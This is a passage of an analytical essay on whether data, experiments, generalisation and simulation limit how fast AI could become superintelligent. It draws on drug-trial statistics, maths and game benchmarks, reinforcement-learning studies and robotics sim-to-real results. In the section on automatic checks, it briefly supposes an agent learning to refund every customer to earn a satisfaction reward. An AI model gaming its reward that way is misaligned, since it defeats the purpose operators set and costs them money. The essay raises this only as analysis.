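The task is still easy when 10% of the answers are wrong, but it becomes enormous as the error rate approaches 50%. At 50%, the answers are unrelated to the question, so even a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from a billion of them.

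Medicine is often near the difficult end. Suppose half of all patients recover from an illness anyway, and a new drug raises the proportion to 55%. Researchers usually design a trial so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of patients needed in each arm, meaning the group that gets the drug and the group that does not, is roughly

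(1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.50)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1,560

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. More than 3,100 people have to take part in order to answer one yes-or-no question. The reason is that each person says so little about it. Even if doctors already knew that exactly half of untreated patients recover, each patient who took the drug would supply only about 0.007 bits of evidence on average.

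Rare harms are harder to detect. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, researchers have to treat about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

### What intelligence can change

A cleverer researcher would run a smaller trial. Suppose the average recovery rate rises from 50% to 55% because the drug raises it to 75% in the fifth of patients who have a particular gene variant and does nothing for the rest. If the researcher works out from existing data which variant matters, she can test the drug only on people who have it. The same formula then gives about 55 patients per arm, down from 1,560. She would have to screen about 550 people to find her 110 participants, but that is still far fewer than the 3,120 participants the original trial needs.

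She could also pick better drugs to test. If one candidate in a hundred works and she tests them one after another, she should expect to run about a hundred trials to find one that works. If she understands the biology well enough that half the candidates work, she should expect to run two. Together the two improvements reduce the expected number of participants from about 312,000 to 220. I. J. Good's machine or Yudkowsky's might do better still. Anyone who argues that experiments take a fixed amount of effort, however intelligent the experimenter, has to account for reductions like this.

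However, the 220 people still have to take the drug, and they will not recover any sooner if a more intelligent researcher designs the trial. Nor could the researcher have reduced the number by analysing the existing results more carefully, because some patients with the gene variant recover and others do not, for reasons that no one has measured. With a better theory, she might find something else to measure that could explain some of this variation, but measuring it would require new observations.

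Other facts have left no trace. Reed mentions Bradley's suggestion that the mix of tasks in the economy may shift in response to AI. If so, no archive could show exactly what work AI systems will have to do in five years, because people will decide that after seeing what the systems can do.

*Limits to Learning* finds a similar limit in the scaling laws, which relate the performance of a neural network to its size and its training data. In a common form,

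*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

where *L* is the network's average prediction error, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the amount of data. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to experiments. However large the network becomes, the term *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup> stays. The essay compares *N* to thinking and *D* to observing, and concludes that data limits any intelligence, whatever its substrate. That is true in principle, but *B* and *b* describe the learning algorithms people have tried so far. A better algorithm could make the term much smaller without collecting anything.

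### A test for particular questions

Because the answer differs so much between questions, a forecaster does better to consider each thing a superintelligence would have to know and ask whether existing data imply it or someone would have to measure it. If the data do imply it, the next question is whether the computation needed to derive it is feasible.

| What the system has to find out | Where the answer is | What it takes to get it |
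|---|---|---|
| Whether a mathematical conjecture is true | Usually implied by the axioms | Computing time |
| Which drugs might treat Raynaud's syndrome | Partly implied by papers in separate fields | Reading for the candidates, then a trial |
| What a well-encrypted message says | Implied, but far too expensive to compute | The key |
| How founders close an investment round | In people's heads, mostly unrecorded | Interviews and recordings |
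| Whether a new drug causes rare liver damage | Absent, apart from hints in similar drugs | Tens of thousands of patients |
| Whether people will buy an unfamiliar product | Absent, since they have not decided | Offering it to them |

The encrypted message shows that data can contain an answer that is impractical to extract. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Solomonoff induction is a more extreme case because no computer can carry it out exactly. When somebody claims that an ideal reasoner could deduce a cure from existing data, it is fair to ask how much computation the deduction would need.

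Thinking without new observations gets furthest in mathematics. Alexander says an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. No measurement could have replaced the proof. But the same equations include the fluid's viscosity, or how thick it is. A chemist might estimate the viscosity of a newly invented engine oil from similar oils, but somebody has to make the oil and measure it to know the value precisely.

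Most questions are harder to classify than these, but an experiment in Yudkowsky's story suggests a test that could help. Teachers there show gifted students the first 32 rows of each picture and ask them to predict the other 224. In a real version, researchers would give an AI system everything published before a group of drug trials reported, check that no trial results had leaked into its training data, and ask it to forecast the outcomes. If it forecast them much better than specialists could, the old data must have implied more than the specialists realised. If it failed, the answers might have been absent from the data, or the system might not have been good enough to find them. A failure by today's models is therefore weak evidence about what a superintelligence would need to measure. To be confident that existing data doesn't contain a fact, a forecaster needs a reason why no trace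 of it could be there, such as that nobody has yet taken the drug.

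## Measuring how far AI systems generalise beyond their training

The further AI systems' skills carry over to work they have not practised, the less real-world experience they need. Results on this vary, but most are consistent with each other once one considers how each test differed from the training. In 2026 AI settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades, while small models that researchers trained to shop online became only slightly better at other simple tasks.

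### How to test for generalisation

The basic method is to test a model on tasks held back from its training. Researchers might train a model on 900 tax questions and test it on 100 others from the same exam. A high score would show that the model had not just memorised the answers, but not that it could advise a client who had lost half her receipts, because the test questions are so similar to the training questions.

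The answers to test questions must also be missing from everything else the model has read. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who lists these problems on his website, pointed out that GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had not known about. The literature search was useful but produced no new mathematics. Testers can prevent this confusion by keeping their questions secret or by asking questions that nobody has answered.

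A better test also varies how much its tasks differ from the training tasks. Pang and Wang did this with an artificial task in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026). They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a short program that turns one string of digits into another, and asked it to find two different inputs that would produce a given output. After reinforcement learning on 18 such programs, the model scored about 90% on six programs it had never seen. It still scored above 80% when they asked for three to six inputs. But it scored 6% on programs whose output and input differ in length.

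The model's written working shows that it usually worked backwards through the program step by step on the familiar kind of problem, but did so less than half the time on the harder sets. Otherwise it guessed whole strings of digits, often until it ran out of space. It had learned a good method but often failed to use it where it was most needed. Testing only on the six unseen programs would have suggested excellent generalisation. Pang and Wang found a partial remedy, which was to add programs with only one possible answer to the training. The model then used the step-by-step method nearly twice as often on the harder problems and scored much better, even though the added training looked less like the test.

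Many tests let a system learn from feedback during the test. A model that fixes a program on its fifth attempt, after reading four error messages, has used feedback that a model that succeeds on its first attempt didn't need. Testers can measure this difference by scoring the first attempt separately and then counting how many attempts the system needs. The difference matters a great deal when feedback is slow. An AI system that learned to design drugs from three failures instead of thirty would be much better, but it would still have to wait for the results of those three failed drugs.

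Outside researchers can't apply all of these precautions to the leading systems, because the developers don't publish their training data. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can say how far a test is from what GPT-6 Astra was trained on. The best-controlled experiments therefore use small, open models, although the most impressive results come from large systems whose training data is not public.

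### Unsolved mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the set in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that the new model scored 98%. Epoch had corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores are not from quite the same test, but corrections of that kind could not explain such a large rise.

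Unsolved problems are better protection against contamination. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom picked them from 652 as the most interesting and difficult. To solve one, a model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model got one attempt per problem, with no internet access, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two problems, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

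Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 problems as solved by 29 October, a quarter of the total. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

The 3% score probably understates what Astra can do in mathematics. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in the year, its proof took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. The companies' own announcements overstate what models can do, because they list successes without giving the number of failures. The benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is designed to fix this by giving every model the same problems and budget.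 Announcements can also make a new model look more exceptional than it is. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that once people knew which problems Astra had solved, they got two older models to prove one of the results, which nobody had thought to ask them to do before.

It is hard to explain these results as recall. According to Quanta Magazine, one recent AI proof used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem, and mathematicians solved other important problems with related techniques within days. But mathematics is where models have had the most practice with automatic correction. An open Erdős problem is new in content and much harder than the training problems, but the same habits of trying special cases and checking each step are still useful. The results are good evidence that practice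 on problems people have solved can make a system better than the best people in the same field, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in fields where it has not practised.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to a new field. It is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions.

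ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
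|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and the maximum amount, so most of the gap seems to come from memory. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparisons with people, because a person doesn't forget their train of thought after every move.

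Neither Astra nor a person can win these games at first sight, so a high score shows that the system learns quickly from feedback, not that it can do without it. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took. Using the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

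This is the best evidence so far for Davidson's claim that AI could become competent at a new job with little experience of it. However, the games give unusually good feedback. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, the player sees it immediately, and a wrong move does almost no harm. ARC Prize says that the benchmark does not represent the complexity of the real world and that it is not claiming Astra is AGI. Keeping the games secret ensures only that Astra had not seen those particular games. It may have practised on thousands of similar ones. If so, learning such games quickly would itself be a trained skill, and might not extend to learning how a hospital ward works.

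### Persuasion and forecasting

Neither conversation nor world events has a proof checker. Superhuman results there could show that skills spread beyond domains with automatic rewards, depending on how the systems had practised.

In experiments reported in June 2026, frontier AI systems out-persuaded expert humans in conversation. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But AI companies routinely train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate convincing replies highly. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the systems are persuasive, but only weak evidence that this ability generalised from other skills, unless it is known that no developer rewarded its model for changing minds or for something close to it.

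More is publicly known about the forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth. The contestants were mostly general language models with added software for research and debate, but their makers had let them practise. A start-up can give its system a snapshot of the news from before some past event, ask for a forecast, compare it with what happened, change the instructions and run it again. *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that one company went further and trained a model on 100,000 past forecasting questions.

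The win therefore shows how quickly a model can get feedback from reality when someone has already recorded it, not that a model can succeed without that feedback. A human forecaster who wants to learn from 100,000 outcomes has to wait for them, but a model can go through an archive of old questions as fast as its computers allow. Models could learn the same way in any other field with dated records of what people knew and what happened next.

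Much of the specialised forecasters' skill also comes from general ability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind them. On that estimate, everything the start-ups add, including the practice, improves forecasting about as much as half a year of general progress. This is some evidence for transfer, although the companies behind the general models may have trained them on forecasting too.

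Forecasting skill also weakened when the question changed slightly. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. Practice on past events helps less with conditional questions, because we can only observe what followed the election result that happened. Experts told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement, and that AI was still below the best human forecasters on such questions.

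Even on ordinary questions, the size of the AI lead is uncertain. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) compares the tournament results to exhibition matches, though its author works with one of the AI forecasting companies. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), written before the September win, reports that a team of professional forecasters had beaten the team of bots in every comparison so far.

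### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is one of the main ways current models improve through practice. If it only made them more reliable at things they could already do, more practice would never teach them to do anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

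A model can get better on average while solving fewer problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, and it has a 99% chance of solving each problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Training then raises its success rate on the first problem to 60% and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises to 30%, but pass@256 falls to about 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

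Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the base model's working on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one benchmark. For 24 of them, at least one attempt was correct at every step.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied how much of a model's behaviour has to change for reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. They used a 4-billion-parameter model and 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. Reinforcement learning raised the model's first-attempt accuracy from 10% to 19%. They then let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions,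 recovered 90% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. Making it write "Wait" at fixed points, as the trained model often does before checking its work, cut its accuracy by more than half. The trained model seems to have learned when to pause, which a fixed rule could not reproduce.

At 256 attempts, the base and trained models were level at about 61%, in line with what Yue and colleagues had found. The hybrid solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model. Zhang and colleagues avoid claiming that training created solutions the base model could never reach.

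*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning makes each simple step more reliable, and that a model can then combine the steps into solutions it could not have produced before. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will succeed 12% of the time. Nobody would have seen the base model complete the task, even though it was arguably already able to.

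Experiments with artificial tasks support this. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models were trained on chains of three functions and tested on chains of up to eight. Reinforcement learning beat imitation of worked examples by an average of about 40 percentage points on unseen combinations. Practice on whole chains of three raised accuracy on unseen chains of four to 43%, compared with 15% for the same amount of practice on single functions. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found something similar in models that operate a computer by typing commands. Skills that were rare before training mostly stayed rare, and the improvement seemed to come from choosing and combining existing skills differently.

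Both sides could be mostly right, because they disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. For a forecaster, going from one success in a million to one in eight is clearly an important gain. But a model must already have the component skills before training can combine them. Since a model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a graded sequence of problems to get the model past its current limit. Such a sequence is fairly easy to write for algebra but would be much harder for closing an investment round, since somebody would have to find easier deals that teach the missing skill.

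### Training in one place and testing in another

Experiments that test a model on a different task from the one it was trained on measure generalisation more directly. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. The environments were an online shop, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world.

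Skills carried over well to harder tasks in the same environment, but hardly at all to other environments. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on easy shopping tasks improved from 17% to 78% on hard ones. Averaged over the five training runs, the same model gained about 41 percentage points in the environment it had trained in and about 3 points in the others. Training in one environment sometimes lowered its score in another, as when its shopping score fell from 29% to 10% after it trained in the grid world. A 3-billion-parameter model also gained about 3 points in unfamiliar environments, so the larger model was no better at transfer in this size range.

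How far training generalises depends on the skill. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model gained about 20 points on a mathematics test whether it had trained on mathematics or on another subject, even puzzles. Its scores in logic and puzzles barely moved unless it trained on those. *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports the same pattern and suggests that it arises because models read a lot of mathematics, code and science during pretraining, but not much abstract logic. If so, training in another subject helps a model use mathematics it has already learned, and it has learned less logic that such training could bring out. This fits Reed's view that coverage in the training data comes first.

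How well a model generalises may depend on what it practises as well as where it practises. *State2State* (2026) compared two ways of training a model in one text-based environment before testing it in a related one. Reinforcement learning on tasks written by people transferred little. Training based on states that the system had reached by exploring transferred better, and random exploration worked better than exploration by a strong language model. A model may generalise better if it learns how an environment behaves instead of how to complete a list of tasks in it.

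All of these models are small, and most of them practised in only one or two settings. Frontier models are far larger and have practised in many more, so they may transfer skills better. Xi and colleagues trained one model in several environments and got good results in all of them, but a model that is good mainly where it has practised would do the same. The experiments give reason to doubt that skills transfer automatically from practice in a few settings, but they don't measure how far skills transfer from practice in a very wide range of settings.

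### What the laboratories' spending suggests

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever also said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar point in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He writes that a model that has read the whole public web still has trouble using simple websites reliably, and that its developers may have to build many RL environments to fix this. Ng does not think this will stop progress, and he expects piecemeal improvements to keep adding up quickly.

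Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that AI companies' spending on RL environments is evidence against imminent AGI. The companies pay other firms for environments that teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they will ever use, because they can learn on the job. Patel argues that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn the same way, and that if they are not, AGI is not imminent.

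One reply is that the companies only need to train a superhuman AI researcher, which will then invent a better way to learn. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that an AI researcher does not need to make good PowerPoint slides, so the companies must be training those skills for another reason. Another reply is that teaching a skill once and copying it is cheaper than having every copy learn it at work. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but not for the small, local skills that make up most jobs. He describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. A human AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel answers that nobody can afford to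 train a model for every laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task.

The macrophage example is persuasive about the models of 2025. The inference from spending is weaker, because an AI company with customers this year would have good reason to teach its models Excel even if it thought there was a good chance of a humanlike learner in three years. The spending is evidence about what companies expect from the next few models, not about how far away they think AGI is. Patel's essay also came nine months before Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra learned unfamiliar games from less experience than the typical person needs. Patel could fairly answer that a game with fixed rules is not much like a biology laboratory. A more informative test would give Astra a few dozen labelled slides from a laboratory it had never encountered and compare it with a new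 technician.

### How scores mislead forecasters

When Astra came out, many people, including TNW in its launch coverage, compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score, with no change to the model. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to nearly 100%. A forecaster who draws a trend line through scores from different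 harnesses will mistake improvements in the harness for improvements in the model's ability to learn.

Partial credit also makes scores hard to compare. The shopping environment that Xi and colleagues used gives some reward for a purchase that meets only part of the request, while the household environment gives all or nothing, so 87% in one and 92% in the other do not mean the same thing. The difference between the two scoring methods grows with the length of the task. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 95% of the time would score 95% if the tester gave a mark for each step, but it would complete the whole task without a mistake only 8% of the time. If its reliability rose to 99% per step, the first score would rise by four points and the second would jump to 61%. Full completion is usually the more relevant measure for the time to superintelligence, because a partly completed task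 is often of little use.

Progress in mathematics does not imply progress everywhere, and assuming that it does is perhaps the most tempting mistake. The journalist Kevin Roose, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks almost nobody is considering that models might "just keep plowing through every discipline the way they're plowing through math". They might, but the experiments give a reason for caution. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on problems with checkable answers with training on open-ended requests, where a second model trained on human preferences scored the replies. Open-ended training improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. By contrast, models that learned only from an automatic checker soon stopped improving at open-ended work, whatever requests they practised on. Anyone who extends the trend in mathematics to running a company needs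 to say how the models' work would be checked there and how long each check would take.

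## Judging whether simulation can replace real-world feedback

A simulator can check a model's work in a second, while a real-world test might take a year. If AI systems could practise running companies or designing drugs in an accurate enough simulation, they could gain centuries of experience in a week, and the time from AGI to superintelligence would depend mainly on computing power. DeepMind has already trained AI systems this way to play board games.

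### How AlphaZero taught itself chess

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games to study. Its neural network started with random parameters. For any position, the network outputs a probability *p* for each move and a value *v* between −1 and +1, which is a prediction of the result. Training repeats four steps:

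1. Before each move, the program looks ahead along 800 lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves it has rarely tried, and it counts how often it explores each one.
2. It picks a move in proportion to those counts, and does the same for the other side until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. The program adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce the penalty

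(*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖<sup>2</sup>

where *π* is the share of the search that went to each move and *c* is a constant. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third keeps the parameters small.

Looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so a network that imitates the search improves, and a better network then makes the next search better. The third step prevents the network and the search from reinforcing each other's errors about what good chess is, because the rules decide who won.

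AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would take about 5,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero then lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program.

This was possible because the program had the exact rules, every game had an unambiguous result, and each additional game took few extra resources once DeepMind had assigned 5,000 specialised chips to playing them. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee adds that a computer that wins at chess on a digital board has won a real game of chess. Designing a rocket that works in a simulator is a different and probably easier problem than building one that flies.

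### Learning from measured proteins

Proteins also follow exact rules, the laws of physics, but nobody could use those laws the way AlphaZero used the rules of chess. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that physical simulation struggled with even moderate-sized proteins, because it needed too much computation and the models of the physics were not accurate enough. AlphaFold instead learned from measured structures, each of which had taken a laboratory months to years to determine. If the average was six months, 100,000 structures represent 50,000 years of laboratory work.

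Synthetic data did help AlphaFold. DeepMind trained a network on the measured protein structures, used it to predict about 350,000 more, and kept only the most confident predictions. A second network, trained from scratch on the measured structures and these predictions, was considerably more accurate.

Models that train on their own output often get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Rare cases disappear first. Suppose one fault causes 1% of real engine breakdowns, and a model that reproduces this rate generates 100 examples of breakdowns. The chance that none of them contains the fault is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. If none does, and the next model learns only from those examples, neither it nor any later model in the chain will be trained on the fault. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows mathematically that a round of such training cannot improve a model's estimates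 without fresh information from the true distribution.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* that repeated training on synthetic data strengthened what language models were already good at and further weakened what they were bad at. That would make AI more jagged, which is the opposite of what the sealed laboratory needs. To counter this, they generated data aimed at the model's failures and filtered it by how uncertain the model was, which improved the model more steadily than other synthetic-data methods.

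Other fixes delay collapse. *ForTIFAI* (2025) changed training to skip tokens the model already predicted with high confidence, which were more likely to be artefacts of machine writing. This let models train on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began.

How much synthetic data is safe depends on how developers use it, and especially on whether something outside the model corrects what it produces. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, cites a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt improvement. That result does not describe every use. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists many results in which mixing in real data reduces the problem, and Transformer reports that the major companies routinely train smaller models on the output of larger ones. AlphaZero trained only on its own games and kept improving,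 because the rules added new information each time they determined a winner.

### Automatic checks and practice environments

In software, tests provide the correction. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software projects, accepts a repair if it passes tests taken from the project. To find out what these tests miss, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written repairs without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

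The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this inconsistency, METR counted 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half the AI repairs that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Some of the rejected code was just untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or did not fix the original problem.

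Reed cites this result as a failure of AI graders, although the grader was an ordinary set of tests. METR does not think it reveals a fundamental limit. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each model had one attempt, with no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments as a human programmer would. The gap still matters a great deal for training, because a model that practises only against the tests gets full reward for a repair that the maintainers would reject, and so is not taught what they want.

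Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that programmers often write a test to confirm one specific change, so the test may reject a different but equally correct solution. METR looked for this problem in a small sample and found it in only one of 27 issues.

RL environments have the same weakness on a larger scale. An environment for training a customer-service agent contains only the complaints its builder thought of. If it rewards the agent for satisfying customers, the agent may learn to refund everyone.

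AI systems could build such environments far faster than people, but they would need to know what to include. Transformer describes the sceptics' catch-22: models do not understand messy workplaces well enough to simulate them, and will not until they have data from those workplaces. An essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that AI help with environments would speed up progress gradually, but that AI systems would struggle to build good ones mostly by themselves. The catch-22 hardly applies in mathematics, because an AI can write a million problems and keep those whose answers are verified as correct.

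### From simulated robots to real ones

Robotics provides the most direct evidence on whether practice in simulation carries over to the real world, because researchers can run the same policy (the trained network that controls a robot) in both. A robot simulator is built from the laws of mechanics and measurements of the robot and its surroundings. It can be wrong about how objects look and how they move when touched. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) describes the errors in movement as much harder to fix.

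Even errors in a simulation's images can make a policy fail in the real world. In *DiffuDepGrasp* (2025), researchers trained a robot arm to grasp objects using a depth camera. Policies trained on perfect images, or on images with random noise added, never succeeded on the real arm. Another method's success rate fell from 91.3% in simulation to 46.3% in reality. The researchers then trained a policy with a realistic model of the camera's noise, and it succeeded in 97.5% of real attempts. The earlier policies had presumably relied on details that real cameras don't capture.

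Simulated practice can sometimes beat real practice. The researchers behind *MolmoB0T* (2026) compared two policies with identical architectures in 120 real trials each. The one trained only in simulation did significantly better than the one trained on a large collection of real demonstrations. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot had to walk to objects and handle them:

| Training demonstrations per task | Average success on the real robot |
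|---|---|
| 100 simulated | 43.3% |
| 100 real | 46.7% |
| 800 simulated | 66.7% |

When the researchers moved the table, the robot's starting point and the objects, the robot succeeded 23% of the time after training on the 100 real demonstrations and 69% of the time after training on 800 simulated ones, which were more varied. Training on 800 real demonstrations might have worked even better, but people would have had to perform every one.

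Results vary widely between tasks. Without real-world practice, the best policy in *AffordSim* (2026) put a banana on a plate in 40% of trials but hung a mug on a rack in only 10%. A policy in *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) did better, succeeding in 21 of 24 real trials, but with so few trials its true success rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 96%.

It is also unclear how much developers can gain by adding more simulated data. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) found that the gains eventually level off, and concluded that simulated data cannot replace real data. However, it measured this plateau using a second simulator in place of the real world. For driving, *SimScale* (2025) found that simulated data helped most when there were only 10,000 real examples, but was still useful with 100,000. Developers may therefore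 get the most from simulation by combining it with a growing supply of real data.

A simulator can be useful for ranking policies even when its scores are wrong. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five robot policies on the same 45 layouts in simulation and in reality. Every policy scored higher in simulation, but the ranking was the same in both, which would happen by chance one time in 120. If that holds more generally, an AI laboratory could choose between policies in simulation and use its few real trials to measure how well the chosen one performs.

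### Learned worlds and simulated people

Where nobody can write down the rules, a developer can train a network, called a learned world model, on recordings to predict what will happen next. The model learns from the recordings, so it is least reliable about actions that nobody in them took. A learner that tries millions of actions will eventually find one that the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

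Odyssey's *Our Path to Superintelligence* proposes selling experience in simulated worlds as a service, and describes five agents that learned to fight as a coordinated team by playing. Odyssey is promoting its own product, and winning simulated fights is not evidence that the skill would work elsewhere. Results on real robots are more modest. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average success rate of 35% after training on about 800 synthetic demonstrations per task and no real ones.

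Lee reports that by 2021 Waymo had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Simulating a thousand miles for every real one greatly reduced the amount of real driving, but Waymo needed the real miles to check and improve the simulator. When Lee wrote, the cars had trouble following directions from police officers. He argues that accurately simulating an officer directing traffic would require simulating the officer's brain.

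War and business are even harder to simulate because they involve people. Lee asks how China could simulate an invasion of Taiwan well enough to find the best strategy. The simulator would need accurate information about secret weapons, soldiers' morale and American public opinion. Most of this information exists but is hidden, and China cannot run practice invasions to see where the simulation is wrong.

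Reed's more speculative objection to simulation concerns facts that do not exist yet, and goes back to a dispute among economists about central planning. In 1920, Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state without markets for land, machines and raw materials would have no real prices for them, and so could not work out the least wasteful way to make something. Friedrich Hayek added that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people, who reveal much of it only by buying and selling. He later described competition as a way of discovering things that nobody would otherwise know.

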